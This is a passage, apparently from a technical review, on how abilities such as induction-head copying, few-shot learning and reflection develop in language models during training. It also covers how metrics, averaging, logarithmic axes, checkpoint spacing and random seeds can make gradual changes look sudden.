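In "The Dursleys had a secret. The Dursleys", the second "D", "urs" and "leys" do not count. The second "The" counts because it follows a full stop and the first one did not. The model still reads every token and can use all of them to predict later ones.

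This rule actively discourages copying, because the model is penalised for wrong copies without being rewarded for correct ones. For example, when "Mrs Potter" first appears after "Mrs Dursley", it forms a new pair, so it counts towards the loss, and copying would wrongly predict "Dursley". Of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in the HAPAX model, six made the token to be copied less likely, compared with two in a normal model.

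Şahin and colleagues trained two billion-parameter models, one normal and one HAPAX, on the same 41.7 billion tokens with the Pythia family's settings. The HAPAX rule removed 13.2 billion tokens, or 31.7%, from the loss. At the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy at continuing a repeated random sequence was 66% lower than the normal model's. Its token-loss difference never made the usual jump and got worse during training. In the normal model, the prefix-matching scores of 12 of 128 heads rose abruptly above 0.8. In the HAPAX model, only one head passed 0.8, and its score rose gradually over 1,800 steps.

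HAPAX lowered accuracy on extractive tasks, as expected. When the model had to pick the first of three words, accuracy was 94.9% with normal training and 19.1% with HAPAX. The results were different for abstractive tasks. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers over 34 of them, with five examples in each prompt.

| Type of task | Normal | HAPAX | Normal, answer kept out of examples | HAPAX, answer kept out of examples |
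|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Translation of single words (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Letters and spelling (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Classifying or answering longer texts (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All 34 tasks | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

The HAPAX model did almost as well as the normal one on the standard test, and did better when none of the examples had the same answer as the test item. Its accuracy also improved on most tasks when the prompt had five examples instead of one, so it was learning from the prompt and not just answering from memory.

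The HAPAX model's lead in the last two columns probably exaggerates its ability. If a task has only two labels and the right one can't appear in the examples, every example has the wrong label. A model can then do well just by avoiding what it has seen, which HAPAX encourages. In the sentiment task, keeping the answer out of the examples lowered the normal model's accuracy from 64.6% to 2.7% and raised the HAPAX model's from 17.4% to 36.8%. Neither change is good evidence of how well the models had learned to recognise sentiment.

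The tasks on word forms, word meanings and translation are better evidence, because keeping the answer out of the examples barely affected them. The HAPAX model scored higher on word forms and word meanings. For example, it gave the right past tense of a verb 78.2% of the time, compared with 55.3% for the normal model. The translation scores are so low that they show only that HAPAX did not make translation worse.

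Removing the induction jump with HAPAX did not delay these abilities either. In two further pairs of runs, accuracy when the examples did not include the answer stayed below 3% until step 3,000 in both the normal and HAPAX models, then rose at about the same time. The normal models' token-loss difference had already peaked by step 1,600. So even in normal training, most of the growth in abstractive ability comes well after the induction jump.

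### How far the HAPAX result goes

A model that trains on fewer tokens might copy less simply because it has learned less. To check this, Şahin and colleagues trained another model that left out the same number of positions from each passage but chose them at random. The results after 5,000 steps were:

| Training | Accuracy on repeated random tokens | Loss on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 93.7% | 2.67 |
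| Random positions left out | 93.5% | 2.70 |
| HAPAX | 13.3% | 3.76 |

Which positions are masked therefore matters far more than how many. The random-masking run covers the period when copying normally appears, but it stops soon after abstractive ability begins to grow, so it can't be used as a baseline for the final few-shot scores.

The main comparison uses one random seed for each kind of training, so the gap between 19.5% and 20.6% could easily be due to chance. The two further pairs of runs used other seeds, but also different hardware and a different number format. They showed the same pattern, with eight or nine strong prefix-matching heads after normal training and one or two after HAPAX. Şahin and colleagues also trained a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters on 52.4 billion tokens. The HAPAX model scored higher, by 25.2% to 23.0% on the standard test and by 30.3% to 18.4%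 when the answer was kept out of the examples. We can fairly safely conclude that abstractive learning survives HAPAX training in models of this size, but not that HAPAX improves it.

The HAPAX model also kept some ability to copy, with about a third of the normal model's accuracy on repeated random tokens, so it is still unclear whether abstractive learning needs a small amount of induction.

Some prefix matching remains partly because previous-token heads are useful for other purposes, such as joining the fragments of a word. Once such a head exists, later heads can use its output even if training doesn't reward them for induction. Şahin and colleagues patched the output of an early layer containing a previous-token head into an untrained copy of the network, and the highest prefix-matching score among the later heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The three heads that scored highest in this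 test were also among the top five in the fully trained normal model, so random starting weights may already favour certain heads.

A stricter version of HAPAX also leaves out near-repetitions, such as "National" with and without a space before it. It removed 52.5% of tokens from the loss and lowered accuracy on repeated random tokens by 89%. This time abstractive accuracy fell too, to 10.9% on the standard test and 12.8% with the answer kept out of the examples. Şahin and colleagues had expected such heavy masking to remove useful training unrelated to copying. That is plausible, but without a run that leaves out 52.5% of positions at random, it is also possible that some abstractive tasks need a small amount of induction. Not all do, since the stricter model still named capitals about as well as the normal one (29.1% against 29.6%) and translated better.

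### A token-loss difference without copying

If abstractive learning can grow while the token-loss difference gets worse, that measure must mostly reflect something else. Şahin and colleagues therefore calculated a second version. They kept only passages in which neither the 50th nor the 500th token completes an earlier pair:

$$\Delta_{\text{non-extractive}} = \operatorname{mean}\left[\,L_{50} - L_{500} \mid 50 \notin \mathcal{M},\ 500 \notin \mathcal{M}\,\right]$$

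On this measure, the normal model improves without a sudden jump, and its scores are statistically indistinguishable from the HAPAX model's. The jump in the original measure therefore seems to come mainly from copying. This makes sense because nearly a third of the training tokens complete a repeated pair, and a model that learns to copy gets better at predicting all of them at about the same time.

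The new measure is also biased, because it selects positions by their actual next token. When a normal model reads "Mrs", it has to give some probability to "Dursley" following again. The new measure includes only the cases where "Dursley" does not follow, so it counts the loss from wrong predictions of a repeat but leaves out the benefit of correct ones. HAPAX trains a model on exactly these cases, so the model's lower loss at both positions is not evidence that it uses context better.

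The same bias could hide a real jump in the normal model. When induction heads form, they should worsen predictions at the selected positions, especially at token 500, where there is more earlier text to copy from. This could cancel out a sudden gain from some other mechanism. The few-shot results don't have this problem, and they also show abstractive learning developing without the usual jump.

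### Adding more practice at copying

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, estimated how strongly each training token engages the induction circuit in a language model with 3 million parameters. The circuit formed sooner when they gave the most relevant tokens more weight in training, and later or not at all when they gave those tokens less. They did not study what else the model could learn without the circuit.

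Sabry and Belz tested whether extra practice at copying leads to better few-shot learning. Their method, Bi-Induct, inserts short snippets between ordinary training texts. A forward snippet is 20 random tokens, a space, and the same 20 tokens again, while a backward snippet repeats them in reverse order. A third version of the training mixes the two at random. The probability of placing a snippet before a text starts at 50% and falls steadily to zero by the end of training:

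$$m(t) = 0.5\left(1 - \frac{t}{T}\right)$$

where $t$ is the number of ordinary tokens so far and $T$ is the total. On average, this adds one snippet for every four texts. Sabry and Belz trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, using three seeds and the same amount of computation for each type of training.

The snippets had little effect on scores on 14 standard few-shot benchmarks. At a billion parameters, the best Bi-Induct version averaged 24.3 and the model trained only on natural text averaged 24.2. On 19 simpler tasks from Todd and colleagues, the smaller models again did about equally well with or without the snippets, but the billion-parameter model trained only on natural text did clearly better than the others. Training only on natural text also made models better at predicting ordinary text at every size, perhaps partly because the snippets replaced some natural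 text.

Sabry and Belz conclude that Bi-Induct reliably increases induction activity, but their measurements support this only for the two smaller model sizes. At those sizes, the best Bi-Induct version had slightly more heads with a positive induction score than the natural-text model (5 against 3, and 8 against 7), and strong induction began two or three layers lower in the network. At a billion parameters, the natural-text model had 12 such heads and the best Bi-Induct version had 6. Only the two smaller sizes therefore show more induction without better few-shot learning. The largest models don't test whether extra induction helps, because Bi-Induct didn't produce any in them.

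The timing of the practice may also have been poor. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) reports that giving extra weight to repeated patterns too early in training delayed induction heads or prevented them from forming, while giving it later, when the model was ready to learn them, sped up their formation. Bi-Induct's snippets were most frequent at the start of training but continued in smaller numbers throughout. Sabry and Belz examined only the final checkpoint, so they can't tell when the heads formed.

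### A circuit can be present without being needed

Sabry and Belz also removed the strongest induction heads from the Bi-Induct models. The table compares the effect on the 19 simpler tasks with the earlier figures for models trained on natural text. All figures are again changes relative to each intact model's score.

| Parameters | Natural text only | Forward snippets | Backward snippets | Mixed snippets |
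|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | −4.9% | −5.3% | −19.2% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −10.3% | −8.3% | −12.5% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −14.5% | −12.9% | −8.7% |

At every size, the model trained only on natural text lost the most. Sabry and Belz distinguish a circuit that has emerged, meaning that tests can detect it, from one that is "load-bearing", meaning that the model's performance depends on it. They suggest that the snippets led more heads to learn induction, and the extra heads acted as backups when the strongest ones were gone.

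The differences are less clear when compared with the effect of removing random heads. In the 0.5-billion-parameter models, removing random heads lowered the natural-text score by 4.2% but raised the forward-snippet score by 3.8%. Removing induction heads therefore lowered the natural-text score by 10.4 percentage points more than removing random heads did, and the forward-snippet score by 14.1 points more, which reverses their order. The natural-text model still has the largest loss at the other two sizes, but at a billion parameters its loss is only about two points larger than the backward-snippet model's.

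The results with backward snippets are also hard to explain with the idea of backups. Backward snippets give no practice at ordinary induction, yet the models trained on them also lost less than the natural-text models. These models did not learn a reverse form of induction either, since the scores for it stayed close to zero in every model.

### How the results fit together

HAPAX and Bi-Induct change training in opposite directions, and neither shows that few-shot learning rises and falls with the amount of induction. However, Sabry and Belz's natural-text models did worse at few-shot tasks without their induction heads. This is compatible with the HAPAX result if models can solve these tasks in different ways. A normally trained model may use induction heads because they are available, while a HAPAX model learns to do without them.

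When Şahin and colleagues removed the two strongest previous-token heads from their normal model, its accuracy fell almost to zero. Removing previous-token heads from the HAPAX model did less damage. Both models could do the tasks when intact, but the normal one depended much more on a few heads that also serve induction.

The choice of tasks also explains part of the difference. Sabry and Belz include extractive tasks, such as choosing a word from a list, and HAPAX models are worse at those as well. The claim that few-shot learning can develop without the induction jump applies to abstractive tasks.

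Some of the removed heads may also have two functions, like the translation and pattern-matching heads that Olsson and colleagues described. They suggested two ways this could work. Copying may be a special case of a more general operation, just as translating English into English is the same as copying it. Or a head may copy when it reads tokens directly, and do something more abstract when it reads the output of earlier layers. In either case, a test on random tokens would identify such a head by its copying, even if its contribution to few-shot tasks came from its other function.

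This would fit the HAPAX result well, since the training could remove much of the copying and leave the other function in place. Function vector heads still formed under HAPAX, as did the heads that copy whole words or names, which scored about as high as in the normal model. Removing the function vector heads hurt abstractive learning more than removing the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores. Function vector heads therefore don't have to grow out of strong, abruptly formed induction heads, but they could still grow out of weak ones, which the HAPAX model had. To find out, one would have to follow individual function vector heads through HAPAX training and check whether they match prefixes early on.

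Heads with two functions could also explain why the ablations hurt Bi-Induct models less. Training on random tokens may produce heads that only copy. These would get the highest induction scores, so Sabry and Belz would have removed them and left the more useful heads in place. Their results can't distinguish this explanation from backups. Repeating their ablations while sparing function vector heads, as Yin and Steinhardt did, would show how much of the natural-text models' drop in performance comes from removing pure induction heads.

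## How metrics, averages and random seeds shape the curve

Şahin and colleagues removed the early jump from a normally trained model's curve by changing only which tokens they averaged over. Researchers had already debated similar effects when studying whether abilities appear suddenly as models get larger.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the small ones. On a test of simple arithmetic, GPT-3 models scored close to zero below 13 billion parameters, as did Google's LaMDA models below 68 billion. Chain-of-thought prompting beat direct answers only at around 100 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues noted that better training data could lower such thresholds.

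Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from the scoring. Over 92% of the claimed cases in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, used one of two metrics. Exact string match gives credit only if the whole answer is right. Multiple-choice grade gives full credit if the model assigns the right option the highest probability, and none otherwise.

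"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the choice of metric can make gradual improvement look abrupt. When GPT-3 models added four-digit numbers and multiplied two-digit ones, accuracy jumped with model size, but the number of wrong tokens in the same answers fell steadily. With more test questions, even the smallest model was better than chance. Image classifiers that improved smoothly with size also seemed to gain an ability abruptly when they got credit only for classifying several images correctly in a row.

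Wei and colleagues had themselves found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss was already improving in small models whose accuracy was still near chance. But they thought the lack of partial credit could not fully explain the jumps in accuracy, because classification tasks with one-word answers also showed them. A threshold can explain some of the jumps on those tasks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the simplest case, in which a score rises smoothly and the metric switches from 0 to 1 when the score passes a fixed value. For the average over a whole test to jump this way, many questions have to cross the threshold at about the same model size. If the questions differ widely in difficulty, the average rises gradually.

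Schaeffer and colleagues left open the possibility that language models have emergent abilities, and later work found some jumps that better metrics don't remove. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a study by Du and colleagues, who compared models by their pretraining loss instead of their size. Some abilities appeared only below a certain loss, even with continuous metrics. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports a similar pattern in models trained on an artificial recall task. Larger models gained the ability after fewer training examples, but models of nearly all sizes had about the same loss when they gained it.

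According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), continuous scores made results on five common benchmarks over 80% predictable from experiments that used 0.01% of the final computation. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, since sharp changes also occur in continuous scores, in the loss on single examples and inside the network. Researchers therefore have to check case by case whether a jump is an artefact.

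### A task with ten steps

Multi-step reasoning is especially prone to the effect that Schaeffer and colleagues described. Suppose a task has ten steps, the model gets each one right with probability $p$, and the steps are independent. The probability of getting all ten right is

$$P = p^{10}$$

| Accuracy per step | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of correct steps | 8.0 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
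| Probability that all ten are correct | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

From the first column to the last, accuracy per step rises by less than a quarter, while success on the whole task becomes more than eight times as likely. A model that gets each step right half the time would solve about one task in a thousand, so it would score zero on a 100-question test nine times out of ten.

The fast rise is real for someone who needs all ten steps to be right, but it isn't evidence that the model has acquired a new mechanism. The effect is much weaker for short tasks. In a two-hop question, raising per-step accuracy from 0.80 to 0.99 raises the accuracy of the whole answer from 0.64 to 0.98.

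Schaeffer and colleagues admit that real errors are not independent. Often one cause produces several of them. If a model understands 80% of the questions and gets every step right on those, but gets every step wrong on the rest, its accuracy is 0.80 per step and also 0.80 for the whole task, not 0.11. Without any assumption about how errors go together, all one can say is that

$$\max\big(0,\ 1 - 10(1-p)\big) \le P \le p$$

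With an accuracy of 0.95 per step, the model could solve anywhere from 50% to 95% of the tasks. Written reasoning also breaks the assumption because a wrong intermediate result can spoil every later step, or the model may correct the mistake and still reach the right answer.

Steps can also differ in difficulty. Suppose a model gets nine steps right 99% of the time, and its accuracy on the tenth jumps from 1% to 99%. Success on the whole task then rises from 1% to 90%, while the average accuracy per step rises only from 89% to 99%. The real jump on the tenth step is clear in the all-or-nothing score but barely visible in the score with partial credit.

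### Smooth averages that hide jumps

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, showed how far this hiding can go. They propose that networks learn separate skills, which they call quanta, each of which a network either has or lacks. If the skill in place $k$ of a ranking by usefulness is needed in a share of examples proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, and the network learns the skills in that order, then the loss still to be removed after $n$ skills is

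$$L_n - L_\infty \propto \sum_{k>n} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \approx \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

This is a smooth power law, the same type of curve that language models follow as they grow. With $\alpha = 0.4$, each doubling of the number of learned skills removes about 24% of the remaining loss.

They then built a task that works this way. In each of its 500 subtasks, the network must determine whether three particular bits out of 100 contain an odd or even number of ones. Some subtasks are much more common than others. The loss on each subtask stayed flat for a time and then dropped, but the drops came at different times, so the average loss fell smoothly.

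The theory fits real text less well. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models of different sizes on about ten million tokens. On some tokens the loss fell at one size, but on most it fell at several. Perhaps predicting most tokens takes many skills, or perhaps the skills themselves develop gradually. The researchers say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything models learn is discrete. They had only one run at each size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise.

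In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) looked for hidden jumps without deciding in advance what skills to test. They trained a three-layer transformer to add three-digit numbers and measured its loss on 5,000 output tokens every 20 steps. When they grouped tokens with similar loss curves, the groups matched the digit's position in the answer but did not separate tokens that require carrying a one from those that don't.

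A single token may depend on more than one skill, so the researchers also split each token's loss curve into parts. A training update moves the weights in many directions at once. For a direction $b$, the part of the change in loss on example $x$ that comes from movement along $b$ is approximately

$$\langle b, \nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle \,\langle b, \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle$$

to which they add a correction for the curvature of the loss. Grouping tokens by these partial curves did find carrying. In the purest group, 97% of the tokens involved a carry, compared with at most 51% when the researchers used whole loss curves. A similar analysis of a small model trained on Wikipedia found groups that correspond to grammatical patterns, such as "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

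Kangaslahti and colleagues report that 35.5% of the groups in the addition task had a breakthrough after the average loss had levelled off. This figure is hard to interpret, because they date a breakthrough by the point where a curve bends most, and even a gentle curve has such a point. Changes along other directions can also offset a sharp change along one, so the model's predictions don't jump. The carrying result is stronger evidence, since it shows that a model can learn a skill people would recognise while its loss curve stays smooth.

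### Axes and checkpoints

A logarithmic horizontal axis can make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose a model's accuracy after $t$ training steps is $1 - e^{-t/1000}$. On a linear axis, accuracy rises fastest at the start and then slows. After 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 steps, it is 1%, 10%, 63% and almost 100%. A logarithmic axis spaces these four points evenly, so the same curve seems to have a plateau, a steep rise and another plateau.

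A logarithmic axis also compresses late changes. A rise between steps 100,000 and 110,000 is only 4% as wide as a rise between steps 1,000 and 11,000, although both last 10,000 steps. This compression made the spread of attention sinks in OLMo look so abrupt. Both axes are valid. A linear axis shows how much training a change took, while a logarithmic axis shows how long it took relative to the training before it.

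Wei and colleagues and Schaeffer and colleagues both used logarithmic axes for model size or computation. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, asked whether transitions are also visible on a linear axis. They trained a 3.6-million-parameter model on Shakespeare, one character at a time, and report an early transition in the statistics of the words it produced that is visible without logarithmic scaling. The result comes from one small model, so it provides little evidence about larger ones.

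The spacing of checkpoints matters more early in training than late. Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart for most of training. Near the end, 1,000 steps is less than 1% of the training up to that point, so a change between two checkpoints was relatively brief. A change between steps 1,000 and 2,000 could have taken as long as all the training before it.

Some studies use much more widely spaced checkpoints. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared models at checkpoints about 20 billion tokens apart. The whole window in which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form would fit between two of these. The wide spacing matters little for Liu and Sun's aim of finding the order in which models learn tasks, but it is too wide to show how sharply they learn the early ones.

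Too few checkpoints can also make a temporary change look permanent. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes models that repeatedly switched between ways of generalising during pretraining. The switches were visible even in a continuous score, the probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. Meanwhile, the models' results on ten common datasets stayed stable.

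### The same training with different random seeds

Most curves of ability against model size show one training run per size. A random seed determines the starting weights and usually the order of the data, and two runs that differ only in their seed can end up with very different abilities. Suppose that successful runs score 90% on some test, unsuccessful ones score 10%, and success becomes steadily more likely as models grow:

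| Model size | Smallest | Second | Third | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of successful runs | 30% | 45% | 55% | 70% |
| Mean score | 34% | 46% | 54% | 66% |
| Median score | 10% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Score of a single run | 10% or 90% | 10% or 90% | 10% or 90% | 10% or 90% |

In this example, the mean score rises gradually, even though no model scores close to it. The median jumps, and a curve made from single runs can jump at any point or go down.

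In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in real networks. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds for each network size. At many sizes the results were bimodal, with one cluster of runs that handled the longer numbers well and another of runs that did not. As the networks grew, the most common score jumped. The mean score and the share of runs above 20% accuracy mostly changed gradually, apart from a sudden improvement between two and three layers.

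To check that all-or-nothing scoring had not produced the clusters, Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error. For each answer they took the loss on its worst token, and then averaged over the test set $X$:

$$E = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \max_i L_i(x)$$

The two clusters remained, which is strong evidence against the view that continuous measures always remove the jumps. It also means that a jump in a single-run curve may reflect a real difference in ability between the models on either side, or the larger model may only have had a more favorable random seed.

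The cluster of successful runs appeared abruptly once networks had at least three layers or, in a separate series, two heads per layer, but successful runs became the majority only at larger sizes. An ability can therefore become possible at one size and typical at a larger one, and an experiment with a single run per size can easily miss the size at which it first becomes possible.

Training large language models hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues imitated different seeds. They took Qwen2.5, a family of open models, replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones, and continued training on a mixture of news and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, the 80 runs of the half-billion-parameter model split into two groups. Runs in one group scored near zero because they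 did not produce valid answers, while those in the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. With the same mixture, the model with 1.5 billion parameters consistently scored around 25% or higher.

The loss on MMLU was also clearly bimodal in the smaller model, while its ordinary training loss was not. So two runs can have similar training losses and still differ in a specific ability. However, these groups differed mainly in their ability to answer in the right format, and all the runs shared most of their starting weights. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how knowledge or reasoning would vary between large models trained from scratch.

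The mean is not always smooth either. In another experiment, small models learned to turn statements into questions from training sets with different shares of sentences that favoured the correct grammatical rule. When that share reached 10%, mean accuracy over 80 seeds jumped from near 0% to 80%, though some runs still failed completely. On a counting task, the successful runs kept getting better as networks got wider, but the mean first fell and then rose because the share of successful runs changed.

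With so much variation, a researcher who looks at enough curves can find almost any shape. A common measure of suddenness, which Zhao and colleagues call breakthroughness, divides the total rise by the square root of the median squared change from one model size to the next. A steady rise through scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 gives $80/20 = 4$, while a sudden rise through 10, 12, 14, 88 and 90 gives $80/2 = 40$. Zhao and colleagues trained the same counting task with 250 seeds and could pick out one series that looked like a textbook breakthrough and another that was nearly a straight line. Schaeffer and colleagues raise a similar concern about BIG-Bench, whose tasks, metrics and model families can be combined in almost 90,000 ways, so some combinations will probably show a jump by chance.

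### When a single prompt starts to work

Zhao and colleagues compared finished models, while Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, followed different seeds through training. They used Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. One of their tests gives the model a string of numbers followed by the same string without its last number, which the model has to supply. They dated this ability to the midpoint between the last checkpoint where the model's most likely next token was wrong and the first where it was right.

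The ability appeared at very different times in different runs, and on average earlier in larger models. Some of the smaller models never acquired it, but all ten runs did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. In the plotted run, the probability of the right number stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. The same general pattern appeared for completing a repeated word, continuing a numbered list and working out which of two people received something.

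All-or-nothing scoring can't explain these jumps, because probability is a continuous score. But measuring probability can still exaggerate them. When a model is choosing between two tokens, its probability for the right one rises from about 5% to 95% as that token's logit goes from 3 below the other's to 3 above it. A steady change in logits can thus look like a jump in probability, and only more closely spaced checkpoints could show whether that happened here.

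Baherwani and colleagues then examined what had changed inside the network. They ran the checkpoint from just before the jump on the same prompt, but replaced the attention patterns of chosen heads with those from the checkpoint just after the jump, leaving the rest of the earlier model unchanged. Replacing the patterns of the 16 heads with the largest individual effects recovered most of the missing probability. For the number string, these heads included a previous-token head and a head that finds the number to copy.

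The earlier model could therefore already use the information once its heads attended to the right places. Baherwani and colleagues conclude that learning where to attend is the bottleneck. This agrees with Zucchet and colleagues' theory that plateaus arise when the answer depends on a few tokens among many. But the later attention patterns depend on every layer below them, and in a copying task, attending to the right number already provides most of the answer. The experiment shows which part of the computation was missing, but not which weight changes produced it.

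#### A task with a known attention pattern

In ordinary text, nobody knows exactly where each head ought to attend. Baherwani and colleagues therefore made up a task in which the correct pattern is known. The network sees 16 random bits and must produce 16 more, each of which says whether the number of ones among three particular input bits is odd or even. In matrix form, with a fixed matrix $A$ that has three ones in every row, the output is

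$$y = Ax \bmod 2$$

A one-layer transformer with eight heads learned this in a series of jumps. At each jump, the loss on one output bit fell sharply as the network learned the matching row of $A$. In one jump, between steps 2,500 and 3,000, two heads went from spreading their attention widely to concentrating it on the three relevant bits. With other seeds, the network learned the rows in a different order. When the researchers pushed attention towards the correct bits from the start, the network learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once.

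With only 16 rows, the jumps are still visible in the average loss, whereas the 500 subtasks of Michaud and colleagues blended into a smooth curve. The task also makes jumps unusually likely. Knowing two of the three bits doesn't help predict whether the total is odd or even, so a partly correct attention pattern doesn't lower the loss. In language, attending to some of the right words usually helps a little. Baherwani and colleagues add that the attention pattern in this task depends only on position, and that heads that search by content, such as induction heads, may learn differently.

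#### What a single prompt can't show

Testing one prompt can show when a model first answers it correctly, but the model starts answering other prompts for the same task correctly at other times. An average over many prompts would rise more gradually. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that a model may learn a procedure at one point in training and learn when to apply it at several others.

In models with 410 million parameters, different copying prompts shared between 2 and 10 of their 16 most important heads, depending on the run. The average overlap was almost five times what would be expected by chance, so the prompts seem to share only part of a mechanism. This comparison covers seven of the ten runs. The other three failed at least one prompt, even though they had solved the one in the main experiment, so solving a single prompt does not show that a model can copy in general.

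All these models have fewer than a billion parameters and the tasks are elementary, so it is an open question whether more complex reasoning appears in the same way. Some of the timing does not seem random. Aoyama and colleagues found that changing the seed barely changed when induction heads began to form. Liu and colleagues tested models from four families on 91 simple tasks and ranked the tasks by when each model first reached 80% accuracy. The rankings, in which copying came early and multi-step arithmetic late, had an average correlation of 0.81 across pairs of models.

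This agreement fell substantially when Liu and colleagues replaced the single accuracy threshold for all models with a fraction of each model's own best score. They also compared models with different designs and data rather than many seeds of one model. Still, the results are compatible if each ability has a typical place in the order and individual runs vary around it.

### Measurements needed to call a change sharp

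*From Approximation to Emergence* recommends using continuous scores, reporting results separately for easy and hard questions, varying the prompts, and looking for internal changes that come before the visible jump.

| Measurement | Mistake it helps to avoid |
|---|---|
| A continuous score for the same outputs | Taking an effect of all-or-nothing scoring for a jump |
| Enough questions to detect very low scores | Taking slow early progress for a complete lack of ability |
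| Results for separate steps, skills and prompts | Missing jumps that an average hides, or generalising from one prompt |
| Several checkpoints during the rise | Taking the gap between checkpoints for the duration of the change |
| Several checkpoints after the rise | Taking a temporary swing for a lasting gain |
| Ordinary and logarithmic axes | Taking an effect of the scale for a sudden change |
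| Many seeds, with every result shown | Taking a lucky run for an effect of model size |
| An internal measure at the same checkpoints | Assuming that behaviour and mechanism changed together |

If 30% of runs at a given model size acquire an ability, an experiment with three seeds will miss it about a third of the time, and one with ten seeds about 3% of the time. It helps to report how long a change takes, for instance as the number of tokens between 10% and 90% of the total rise, and to compare this with the length of training before the change.

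By these standards, Olsson and colleagues documented the early jump in the token-loss difference well for their small models. They used a continuous measure and had about 40 checkpoints inside the window. They trained each model only once, but seeds had little effect in the experiments of Aoyama and colleagues, so the jump is unlikely to be the result of a lucky run. For the largest models, the checkpoints are too far apart to show how sharp the jump was.

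## How multi-step reasoning improves in language models during training

Written and latent reasoning can improve at different rates, and progress also depends on the training phase. During pretraining, the model gets a graded error signal for every token. During reinforcement learning, which usually follows, it writes whole answers and often gets only one pass-or-fail reward for each. Average scores mostly rise steadily in pretraining, but during reinforcement learning they can plateau for a long time and then jump.

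### Written reasoning during pretraining

The AI company DeepSeek described reflection, in which a model re-examines its own written reasoning, as emerging through reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) found signs of it much earlier, in tests of 40 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 2, a family of open models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters.

The test problems came from six collections covering mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge. For most of them, Essential AI had a stronger model insert small errors into a correct chain of thought so that it led to a wrong answer. Essential AI then added the word "Wait," and let the checkpoint continue. In a second version, the checkpoint continued from its own faulty reasoning.

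Essential AI compared accuracy with the logarithm of pretraining compute, which it estimated as

$$C = 6nt$$

for $n$ parameters and $t$ training tokens. For example, the 7-billion-parameter model had used about $8 \times 10^{21}$ operations after 198 billion tokens. The table gives the correlations with $\log C$, where 1 means a perfect straight line.

| Problems | Correct answers after planted errors | Correct answers after own errors | How often the model pointed out its own errors |
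|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| CruxEval (find a program's input) | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| CruxEval (find a program's output) | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.75 |
| GSM8K-Platinum (cleaned version) | 0.84 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Average | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.72 |

At least one answer was correct in 231 of the 240 combinations of checkpoint and problem set with planted errors, compared with 154 with the model's own errors. One correct answer is easy to get in a large set, and the GSM8K set with planted errors has 9,070 problems. The sets with the model's own errors are much smaller and harder because they contain only problems that every checkpoint of that model size had got wrong. For the largest model, the GSM8K-Platinum set has 50 problems. The weaker correlations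 in the middle column may therefore partly reflect the choice of problems.

The right-hand column suggests that models learn to point out their own mistakes more readily than they learn to fix them. On a task where models had to find a program's input, Essential AI directly observed that checkpoints began to acknowledge errors well before they began to correct them.

A model that answers correctly despite planted errors may have ignored the faulty reasoning and solved the problem afresh, without noticing the errors. Essential AI counts this as "implicit" reflection, so it also used a language model to detect answers that openly acknowledge a mistake. On the two school mathematics sets, the share of problems solved with such an acknowledgement rose strongly with compute (correlations of 0.86), while the share solved without one did not (0.01 and −0.01). On TriviaQA, both shares rose, probably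 because its questions mainly test knowledge.

Changing the prompt helps to separate noticing an error from fixing it. On GSM8K-Platinum, Essential AI compared the usual "Wait," with no added words and with an explicit statement that the reasoning contained a mistake. Accuracy with "Wait," closely followed

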